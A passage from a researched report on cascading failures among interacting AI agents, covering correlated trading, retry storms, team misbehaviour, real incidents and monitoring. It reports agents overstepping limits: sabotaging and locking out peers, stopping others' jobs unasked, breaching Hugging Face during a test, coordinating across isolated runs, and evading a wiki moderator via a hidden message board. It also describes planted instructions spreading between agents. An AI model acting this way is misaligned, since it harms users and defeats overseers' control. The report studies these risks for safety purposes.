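Less herding doesn't necessarily mean more varied decisions. In the version of the experiment where herding could be profitable, three of the four models bought on every good signal and sold on every bad one. Their trades differed because their signals differed, so all three would have made the same trade if they had received the same signal. Hansen and Lee did not set out to test monoculture, and the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

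Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining variation was more correlated between more capable models. Having the same developer had no significant effect on the correlation. Averaging the responses of even an unlimited number of models would have removed only about half of this remaining variation.

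They then simulated markets in which one family of models traded alongside random traders. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were models, because the models agreed with one another and were right.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments a round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. This was a severe test, since the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value. But it shows how similar decisions can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on the information the agents share.

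Mixing models may help, though counting the models in a market can overstate its diversity. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), trading agents from four model families delegated research to a common set of models, so agents that looked different relied on the same ones. GPT-5.5 handled about 60% of the recorded steps. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) puts five agents from each of three families in one market and lets them choose whether to trade. If two families mostly stay out on a given day, the third supplies most of the orders.

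Differences between AI models don't guarantee a stable market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that markets with AI agents could behave in many different ways, making it hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents expected recent price trends to continue, as many human investors do.

### What financial authorities have warned about

In a February 2025 speech exploring hypothetical scenarios, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Hansen and Lee note that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the related risk of market concentration that year.

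Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook listed "more correlated trading" among the possible risks of AI in her speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026). She attributed this concern to policymakers and academics and did not cite market data for it. She also described Hansen and Lee's finding that AI agents could reduce herding. Both can be true, because agents can trade alike without copying one another.

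These warnings rest mostly on theory, experiments and experience with older trading programs. Hansen and Lee say it is too early in the adoption of AI for its effects on whole markets to have appeared. They do cite one study of real investors, which used ChatGPT outages to show that the service already influences trading decisions and market outcomes. One model could therefore plausibly influence many investors at once, but those investors might still use it to make different trades.

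### From test questions to live systems

Models that agree on test questions won't necessarily act at the same time in a live system. A typical test gives every model the same question in the same words. Real users have different goals, savings, data and instructions, so two agents on the same model may have good reasons to do opposite things. A correlation of 0.56 between errors on a test therefore can't be used directly in the formula for 10,000 traders.

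However, those differences would have to be very large to remove the problem. Suppose 98% of the variation in what agents do comes from users' circumstances, which are unrelated from one user to the next, and the other 2% comes from the models' judgement, which has a correlation of 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which still makes the typical imbalance ten times as large as it would be among independent agents. Shared news feeds and default instructions would raise the correlation further.

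The effect of similar decisions also depends on when agents act on them. Ten thousand sales over a month may have little effect on a market that could not absorb them in a minute. Tests of whether models make the same errors don't measure when agents would act.

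## What happens when AI agents interact: experiments and incidents

Researchers have begun to test groups of agents in settings where timing matters. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

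This resembles the retry storms behind many cloud outages. It doesn't prove congestive collapse, though, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had asked less often.

Agents that reason alike also struggle to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that saw the same record and chose separately where to send their requests. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. With the Sol model, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents chose option A almost equally often in both cases (160 and 158 of 216 choices, across 24 groups). The different numbers changed only how those choices were split within each group, so a total count would not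 have revealed the problem. With the Haiku model, the numbers made no difference because every agent always chose A.

### Separate agents for separate people

Agents that share a resource will often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team agents could message one another.

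| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline, 4 users | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, 17 to 52 callers | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the team did.

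The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that acted at all fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, even though it could hurt the users whose jobs were stopped. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

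The problem with group orders was timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it had read the message before paying in only 47% to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. When they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams without a messaging channel did better than teams with one (81.0% against 69.5%). The teams without the channel could still read shared patient notes.

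The other agents all depend on the coordinator, a drawback that these scores don't capture. The researchers left out some runs in which the model provider's service failed, and a single coordinator would probably have done worst in those runs.

Conflict can be worse when the users' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. As in BAD GADGET, no arrangement could satisfy all three. The agents treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to lock each other out and sabotage each other's work. Each act of sabotage gave the others a reason to retaliate, in a reinforcing feedback loop. But the loop often ended without human help. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never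 settled.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents can also behave badly when they share a goal. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents achieved more for the business than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why.

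In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases. Catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

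Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

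The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or even from a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer had one part of the program to write. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Another Claude model labelled the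 behaviour from the transcripts, so the analysis depends on that model's judgement.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy had two parts:

- The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work.
- One programmer became responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file.

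Together these brought teams up to about the single-agent level on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams running on Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below that level. The specification alone helped a little. It did not lead the agents to test more, so it apparently helped by making their decisions more cautious.

The teams that caught fewer cases than the single agent also spent less money, so it is debatable whether the single agent is a fair baseline. But few hospitals would accept missing more cases to save money, given that the instructions described a missed case as fatal. All the models came from one developer, so other companies' models may behave differently.

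Working together has benefits too. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code, and Anthropic judged the two methods comparable after allowing for these differences. Each method found flaws the other missed, and only 12 appeared in both sets.

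### Markets and conventions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses. Each customer needed certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worthless. For example, an order with an average price of $20 was worth $40 to the customer if everything matched. A customer who paid $18 for it was $22 better off, but one who paid $18 for an unsuitable order lost $18.

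When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, but by only 4% with GPT-4o.

Agents running on every model also favoured the first offer they received. They accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never accepted the third. The researchers describe this as a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for speed, although it was 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Mixing models would not have removed the bias, since they all shared it. If it persists in newer models, businesses could gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. The experiment could not test whether businesses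 would respond this way, because its agents did not learn from earlier sales.

Groups of agents can develop habits that no individual agent has. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which randomly paired agents each picked a word from a short list. Each pair received a reward if the words matched and a penalty if they didn't. After many rounds, the whole group settled on one word without a leader.

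Each agent that adopts a word makes it a safer choice for the next, so the convention strengthens itself. Some groups settled on words that agents were unlikely to pick on their own, so tests of individual agents would not have predicted the outcome. Such a convention could be useful, for example if it gave agents an orderly way to share a queue, but a harmful one could be hard to change.

### How a mistake travels as text

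Most software exchanges data in fixed formats, which lets a program reject a message with a missing field. Agents mostly exchange ordinary text, and a sentence with the wrong number in it is as readable as one with the right number. Suppose a supplier charges $4,000:

1. Agent A misreads the invoice and writes $400 in the shared notes.
2. Agent B copies the figure into a budget.
3. Agent C checks the budget against the notes and reports that the two agree.
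4. Agent A reads C's report and treats it as confirmation of the original figure.

Three agents now support the figure, but only one looked at the invoice. Their agreement can be much weaker evidence than agreement among agents that worked independently. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, either answer is equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If they work independently and all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If two of them copy the first, they are right only 80% of the time, although their reports may look the same. Agents that pass on each other's output can also spread text that someone has deliberately written to move from agent to agent.

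Evidence on how often this happens is patchy. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Mert Cemri and colleagues classified failures in about 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. About 44% of the faults lay in a system's design, such as agents repeating steps, 32% arose between agents, and 24% involved checking. Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks (17.3%) were much more common than agents withholding information (0.85%) or ignoring another agent's input (1.9%).

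Later researchers introduced faults on purpose. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a set of tests from February 2026 that used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. In one test, an agent was instructed to accept everything another agent told it. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly. The system's layout also mattered. Systems that passed work down a line without returning to earlier steps were extremely vulnerable, while those that revisited their work scored 79% to 91%.

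Making agents more suspicious of each other is only a partial solution. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and newer models were better at using contradictions to identify the liar. In a separate test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent held other facts that the rest of the group needed. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent that distrusted everyone might have caught the liar in the first test, but it would also have dismissed the facts it needed from other agents in the second.

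Groups of agents also correct mistakes, but studies that cover only failures can't show how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies what goes wrong in agents' discussions, but by design it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-documented real cases of agents influencing one another involve OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a swarm of them had used the site as a message board. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that the agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts.

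That is only about 160 to 200 edits a day. Most web servers could handle far more, so the shortage was probably of human time to review the edits rather than computing power. The site's moderator also had no control over the agents. Reid and colleagues say agents are hardest to control in open environments like this, where no central authority governs them. Cloudflare faced a similar problem in 2019, when only other companies could stop the leak that was disrupting its traffic.

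The activity may have been more widespread. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

In July 2026, another group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their security skills. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, drawing on a talk by OpenAI researchers, reports that the agents left messages for one another, used methods that others had shared, and in at least one case reasoned that the attack should continue because other agents were taking part. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate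 between test runs that were meant to be kept apart.

Several agents clearly interacted in these cases, but it is uncertain how much the interaction changed their behaviour. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Many agents may have misbehaved because they faced the same test, and only some because of what other agents had written, just as a storm can bring down many power lines without one failure causing the next. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for those tests, so the incident is weak evidence of how far such behaviour would spread under normal supervision.

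Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, but they belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Agents interact on the network when they reply to one another's posts, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many were active, how many followed the same owner's instructions, or whether a post changed what other agents did elsewhere.

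A single agent can cause many everyday failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems that includes runaway loops, overspending and unlimited retries. The retries would become a shared problem if many agents sent them to the same service, as in Anthropic's queue experiment.

Agents that repair computer systems could cause a more serious kind of failure. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that companies will let agents respond to outages without waiting for approval. Hochstein expects the agents to succeed often, but eventually to meet a fault they can't fix and make it worse while engineers struggle to stop them. In a similar incident at AWS in October 2025, automatic health checks removed working capacity, but those checks followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

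None of these incidents matches the earlier market or cloud cascades in both scale and mechanism. The Hugging Face attack comes closest in mechanism, because some agents based their actions on what others did, but there is no evidence that it set off failures across many organisations. The 2019 route leak disrupted about 2,400 networks in two hours, while the known activity of OpenAI's agents affected one company, one wiki and perhaps a dozen other small sites. The queue experiment produced a flood of requests like those in cloud outages, but only in a test.

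The lack of a larger incident is weak evidence that agents are safe together, because companies still rarely connect their agents on purpose. Some incidents may also be missing from the public record. OpenAI knew about the incident on the German wiki for weeks before journalists revealed it.

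## Which failure mechanisms would recur among AI agents

The failures of older systems suggest which mechanisms to look for among AI agents.

| Case | Trigger | What linked the parts | What amplified the failure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route leak, June 2019 | Split routes that escaped from one provider | Networks' trust in their neighbours' routes | Routers' preference for smaller prefixes, and Verizon's many neighbours | The provider stopped sending the routes to its customer |
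| Hedge-fund losses, August 2007 | Probably one large fund closing its positions | Similar portfolios | Forced or hurried sales by funds that had borrowed heavily | Apparently, an end to the hurried selling |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Probably a large automated sale in a nervous market | Arbitrage between futures and shares | Fast resales, a selling program that followed volume, and buyers pausing together | A five-second pause in futures trading, then the return of buyers |
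| Google Cloud outage, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | The same code and policies in every region | Simultaneous restarts in some large regions | Engineers switched off the faulty code and limited restarts |
| Crypto crash, October 2025 | Tariff threats | Borrowed bets on coins that fell together | Forced sales, and margin that lost its value | Exchanges closed or took over the failing positions |
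| AWS outage, October 2025 | An empty address record | Many services' reliance on one database | Repeated requests, and automatic removal of working machines | Engineers limited new work and switched off some automation |

The triggers have little in common, so a list of past triggers would be a poor guide to the next one. The links and amplifiers are much more alike. In most of these cases, the failure seems to have ended when a person or an automatic rule cut back the activity that was spreading it.

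### Correlated strategies

Agents crowd into the same choice if they see the same signal, judge it in similar ways and act at about the same time. This does harm mainly when the thing they choose has limited capacity.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which fifty agents each had one load to send per day for 30 days and ranked their top three carriers. In the main version, they could choose from all twenty carriers. On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, but could have carried only about two to four average loads. When agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini faced the same set of carriers, they all favoured the cheapest of the well-established, highly reliable ones, so each agent's choice was sensible.

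Crowding then eased as full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices. The top three carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% to 42%, compared with about 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In the process, the average price shippers paid nearly doubled.

The agents were still far less alike than copies of a simple program. Carriers served only 23% of loads when every shipper used the same fixed scoring rule, and about 90% when language models chose. Part of that difference probably came from the agents' instructions, which gave them five different priorities.

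Early studies cited in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also suggest that agents' demand is more uniform than people's. But models can differ in what they buy. In the mock shop built for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time.

There is therefore good evidence that AI agents make similar judgements, though nearly all of it comes from tests. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites one field study that found signs of monoculture in cryptocurrency markets as people gained access to generative AI. It is much less certain that large numbers of live agents would act at the same moment.

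### Reinforcing loops

A feedback loop grows only if agents react to something their own actions change and the loop gain is above 1, meaning each round of reactions is larger than the last. Retry storms meet both conditions without any new behaviour, because agents resend failed requests just as ordinary software does. Anthropic's queue and sabotage experiments suggest that small groups of agents can get into such loops.

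Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a larger loop in electricity trading. A favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy, which raises the price slightly. Agents that follow price trends then buy too. Trade publications report the rise, and agents that read the news treat the reports as a new reason to buy. The loop passes through text as well as prices, so language models could take part in every step.

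This scenario is hypothetical. Darius and colleagues cite evidence that human traders in energy markets followed the crowd during crises, but they don't claim that mature trading agents would chase a price indefinitely. The models in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment rarely followed the crowd unless their instructions encouraged it. There is reasonable evidence that loops can form among a few agents, but almost none yet of a runaway loop among thousands.

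### Shared dependencies

A single shared component is enough for one failure or change to affect many agents at once, and many agents already rely on such a component. The Gemini safety-filter failure of February 2026 affected a whole family of models, whatever task each agent was doing.

A component can also change without failing. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases shifted substantially between products when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release. The preview favoured the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured the top. If thousands of shoppers had used agents on that model, the update could have moved their spending all at once without any of them choosing to change.

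Some dependencies are hard to trace. Agents often use tools that strangers publish online, and coding agents now write many of those tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents that run on the same model could write the same mistake into tools that look unrelated.

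This mechanism has the strongest evidence of the four, because it has already caused failures and depends least on how agents behave.

### Conflicting automated repairs

Repairs conflict when two programs can change the same thing and each treats the other's work as a fault. For example, one agent might save money by switching off three servers whenever the servers are less than 50% busy, while another protects speed by adding three whenever they are more than 60% busy. Ten servers that are 48% busy become seven that are 69% busy, then ten again, and the cycle repeats. With nine servers, neither agent would act, but they never reach nine because they change three at a time. If they changed one at a time, they would stop at nine.

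Automation with fixed rules has already failed in similar ways at AWS and on the gaming platform whose servers kept going to sleep. There is less evidence for AI agents. Hochstein predicts unsupervised repair agents, which would create the conditions for such failures, but these agents are still a forecast. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, agents running on its newer model nearly always reached a truce. Agents may therefore be better than fixed rules at noticing a conflict, at least when they can see who is making the other changes.

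### When shopping agents switch suppliers together

Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as insurance or household energy, in which a few companies sell nearly the same service and many customers leave the choice to agents. One company cuts its price slightly and the agents all switch to it. The company responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all leave for another company.

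A simple model shows when this would happen. It is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real market. There are two suppliers, and the gap is the percentage difference between their prices. In each round:

- A gap of 1% moves *m* percentage points of all customers to the cheaper supplier.
- Each point of customers that moves narrows the gap by *r*%, because the busier supplier raises its price or the other one cuts its own.

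A gap of *g* therefore moves *mg* points of customers, which narrows the gap by *mrg*. This gives:

next gap = (1 − *mr*) × current gap

| Round | *m* = 5 | *m* = 15 | *m* = 20 | *m* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.5% | −1% | −2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.125% | −0.125% | −1% | −8% |

*Illustrative figures with r = 0.1. A minus sign means that the other supplier has become the cheaper one.*

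The suppliers follow the same rule in every column, so the results differ only because of the agents' eagerness to switch. Each round, the gap halves when *m* is 5, but reverses and doubles when *m* is 30. The loop gain is the absolute value of 1 − *mr*, and the market settles only if *mr* is between 0 and 2. With *r* at 0.1, *m* must be below 20. If suppliers adjusted their prices more sharply, the limit on *m* would be lower.

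Real swings could not grow for ever, since the last figure in the table would require 120% of customers to switch. If each supplier starts with half the customers and can lose no more than it has, the market with *m* at 30 ends up with every customer switching in every round. Each time, the agents overshoot the 60–40 split that would close the gap, so the gap alternates between 6% one way and 4% the other.

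Contracts can prevent this. If only a tenth of customers are free to leave in any round, a 1% gap moves 3 points instead of 30, and the gap shrinks by 30% each round.

**Varied thresholds** can also stop agents from all switching at once. Suppose the more expensive supplier's customers use agents that switch only for a minimum saving, and these minimums are spread evenly from nothing to 10%. A 1% price gap moves a tenth of those customers, or 5 points of the market, and the gap falls to 0.5%. Everyone who would switch for that little has already gone, so the switching stops. If all the agents had a threshold of 0.5%, half the market would move at once and the gap would jump to 4% in the opposite direction.

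**Delays** help only if they spread out the switching. If each agent waits a random time of up to ten rounds and then checks the price again, about a tenth of them act in each round, much as with contracts. But if every agent acts on the previous round's price, the limit on *m* falls from 20 to 10, because the agents keep moving after the gap has closed.

Agents can respond strongly to small price differences when products are otherwise identical. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight identical listings, except that one was 1% cheaper. Random choice would have picked the cheaper one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it less than 37% of the time and GPT-4o up to about 75%, so the discount moved GPT-4o's choices by up to roughly 60 points. Newer models missed the cheaper listing less often. A better shopping agent could therefore benefit its owner while making the market less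 stable. In most real markets *m* would be much lower, because suppliers differ and few customers reconsider every day.

In simulations so far, this type of feedback has settled. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents produced prices that swung but quickly converged, as prices do when *m* is 15. The crowding in the freight market also eased without the swings growing.

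### The case for concern

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that networks will change as agents take over tasks from people. Software is easy to copy, so a network can have many more members. Agents exchange information and act faster than people, and because they can do many kinds of task, each may connect to more others. More connections tend to raise R, the average number of further failures per failure, and greater speed leaves people less time to intervene.

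Hammond and colleagues add that many of these agents will probably run on a few similar models. Like the high-frequency traders in the 2010 flash crash, each agent could behave normally and still contribute to a failure of the whole system.

Several mechanisms may also operate at once. In the electricity scenario, trend-following agents push the price up. Sellers' agents then learn that competitors match their price rises, so the price stays high. Darius and colleagues call this arrangement fragile because a small disturbance can end it suddenly.

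These arguments make a good case that large cascades among agents are possible, but they don't show how likely such cascades are. For instance, Hammond and colleagues discuss chaotic behaviour, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. This behaviour appears in models of many learning programs, but as of early 2025 they knew of no case in frontier AI systems.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

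**Agents are slower than trading programs.** A language model typically takes seconds or longer to decide, while a trading program can react within milliseconds. This makes a crash like that of May 2010 less likely if agents place each order themselves. But a slow cascade is still dangerous if people take even longer to understand it. The losses of August 2007 built up over days, and the AWS backlog over hours. Agents can also write fast programs to act for them, as they did in Anthropic's queue experiment.

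**Agents have varied goals.** In the freight market, giving agents different goals reduced crowding but did not reliably prevent it. By the last week of a typical run, agents told to save money had spread across the cheap carriers, while those told to seek reliability had gone to the expensive ones. But in another run under the same rules, one carrier received 58% to 68% of the first choices of agents with three different priorities. Using models from three companies had no clear effect, although five runs were too few to rule out a modest benefit.

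Variety among agents can also cause problems. Darius and colleagues imagine a market with agents that follow trends, agents that bet against trends, and agents that fake trends to profit from the followers. Betting against trends steadies prices, but the market could still swing unpredictably between bubbles and crashes. The researchers offer no measurements of how likely that is.

**Agents can reason about collective effects.** An agent that expects many others to make the same choice could choose differently. Older routers and trading programs would not do this. Experiments suggest that current agents are better at understanding this problem than at solving it.

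Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 models to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, with some told to match another player's answer and others to avoid matching it. When they had to differ, people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, while models playing against copies of themselves did so 27% of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average. They matched less often when instructed to write a long list and choose from it at random, or when paired with a different model.

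*Theory of Scene* (2026) suggests that one reason failures would recur among AI agents is that an agent trying to predict an identical agent only reproduces its own uncertainty. The paper's method worked better because it assigned roles based on visible differences between the agents' situations.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Agents choosing at random, with odds matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds in two of the set-ups.

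That comparison is harsh, because the scoring rewarded an agent for staying away only when the resource was overloaded. Agents that randomised their choices so that using the resource and staying away had equal expected scores would have overloaded it in 50% to 57% of rounds in the same two set-ups. The smaller models therefore overloaded it about as often as self-interested agents would. The larger models overloaded it more often, but Mori and Johnson caution that they did not fully control the comparison between model sizes.

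**Platforms can throttle agents.** This is the most convincing doubt, because most agents act through services that can refuse or slow their requests. In the freight market, refusals were the main reason the crowd dispersed. Even when Ezaki and colleagues slowed the carriers' price changes to a fifth of their usual rate, the original favourite lost most of its share by the end of the month. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left worked better still, preventing most of the initial crowding, cutting the final concentration by about a third and roughly doubling the shippers' gains.

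However, a platform controls its own service but not the agents that use it, as the German wiki incident showed. An agent that one supplier turns away may go straight to the next, and if thousands do this at once, the next supplier receives the surge.

### What is new

Older automated systems mostly followed rules that engineers could inspect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user of an AI agent sets the goal, while the agent picks the means and can change them as it learns more. This ability can end a conflict, as it did in Anthropic's truces, but it also makes measurements go out of date. If engineers find that R is 0.3 this month, they can't assume it will be the same next month, because the agents may have found a new tactic or their developer may have updated the model.

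Agents can also act in several domains. A router can't buy electricity and a trading program can't rent servers, but one agent could do both. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard already lets cardholders in Australia authorise agents to make purchases, through a service launched in January 2026. Agents that act in several domains can carry a failure between systems whose engineers have never had to consider each other's work. In the fictional disaster of *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, companies that can't rent cloud servers switch on their own servers, and agents at the power utilities respond to the extra demand with rolling blackouts.

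Finally, agents pass on errors in ordinary language. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The requested styles, such as a humorous one, probably caused some of this loss, and newer models may preserve facts better. But every version was still readable, so a format check would have missed the errors.

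Text can also carry instructions. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the instructions would reach about a thousand agents in ten steps and a million in twenty. Attackers have also tried planting instructions in practice. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents, though not all of them necessarily succeeded. An ordinary mistake contains no instruction to copy itself, so it would probably spread less reliably than a deliberate attack.

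## What monitoring could catch a cascade among AI agents

Shopping agents can each behave sensibly but together cause prices to swing, so checks on individual agents can miss the danger. Population-level monitoring measures what many agents do together. Its usefulness depends on timing, because engineers may have years to remove a hazard before anything fails but only minutes to act once a cascade begins. Investigators working afterwards depend on whatever records people kept.

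### A hazard that engineers found before it caused a blackout

Europe's power grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small German generators, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rules did no harm while solar power was negligible. But by 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage networks that the rules covered, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys.

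*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9 GW of solar power could have cut out at the same moment. Döring put the worst case at about 14 GW. The European grid's reserves could cover a sudden loss of only 3 GW, so the frequency would have fallen sharply. At 49.5 Hz, a separate set of automatic cut-offs would have shut down plants with another 27 GW of capacity. The frequency in Germany had already reached the 50.2 Hz trigger during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006.

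Engineers could find this hazard by arithmetic. A published rule set the cut-off frequency, and the grid operators knew roughly how much solar power was connected and how much they could safely lose. Testing the panels one at a time would not have revealed the hazard, because each panel did what the rule required.

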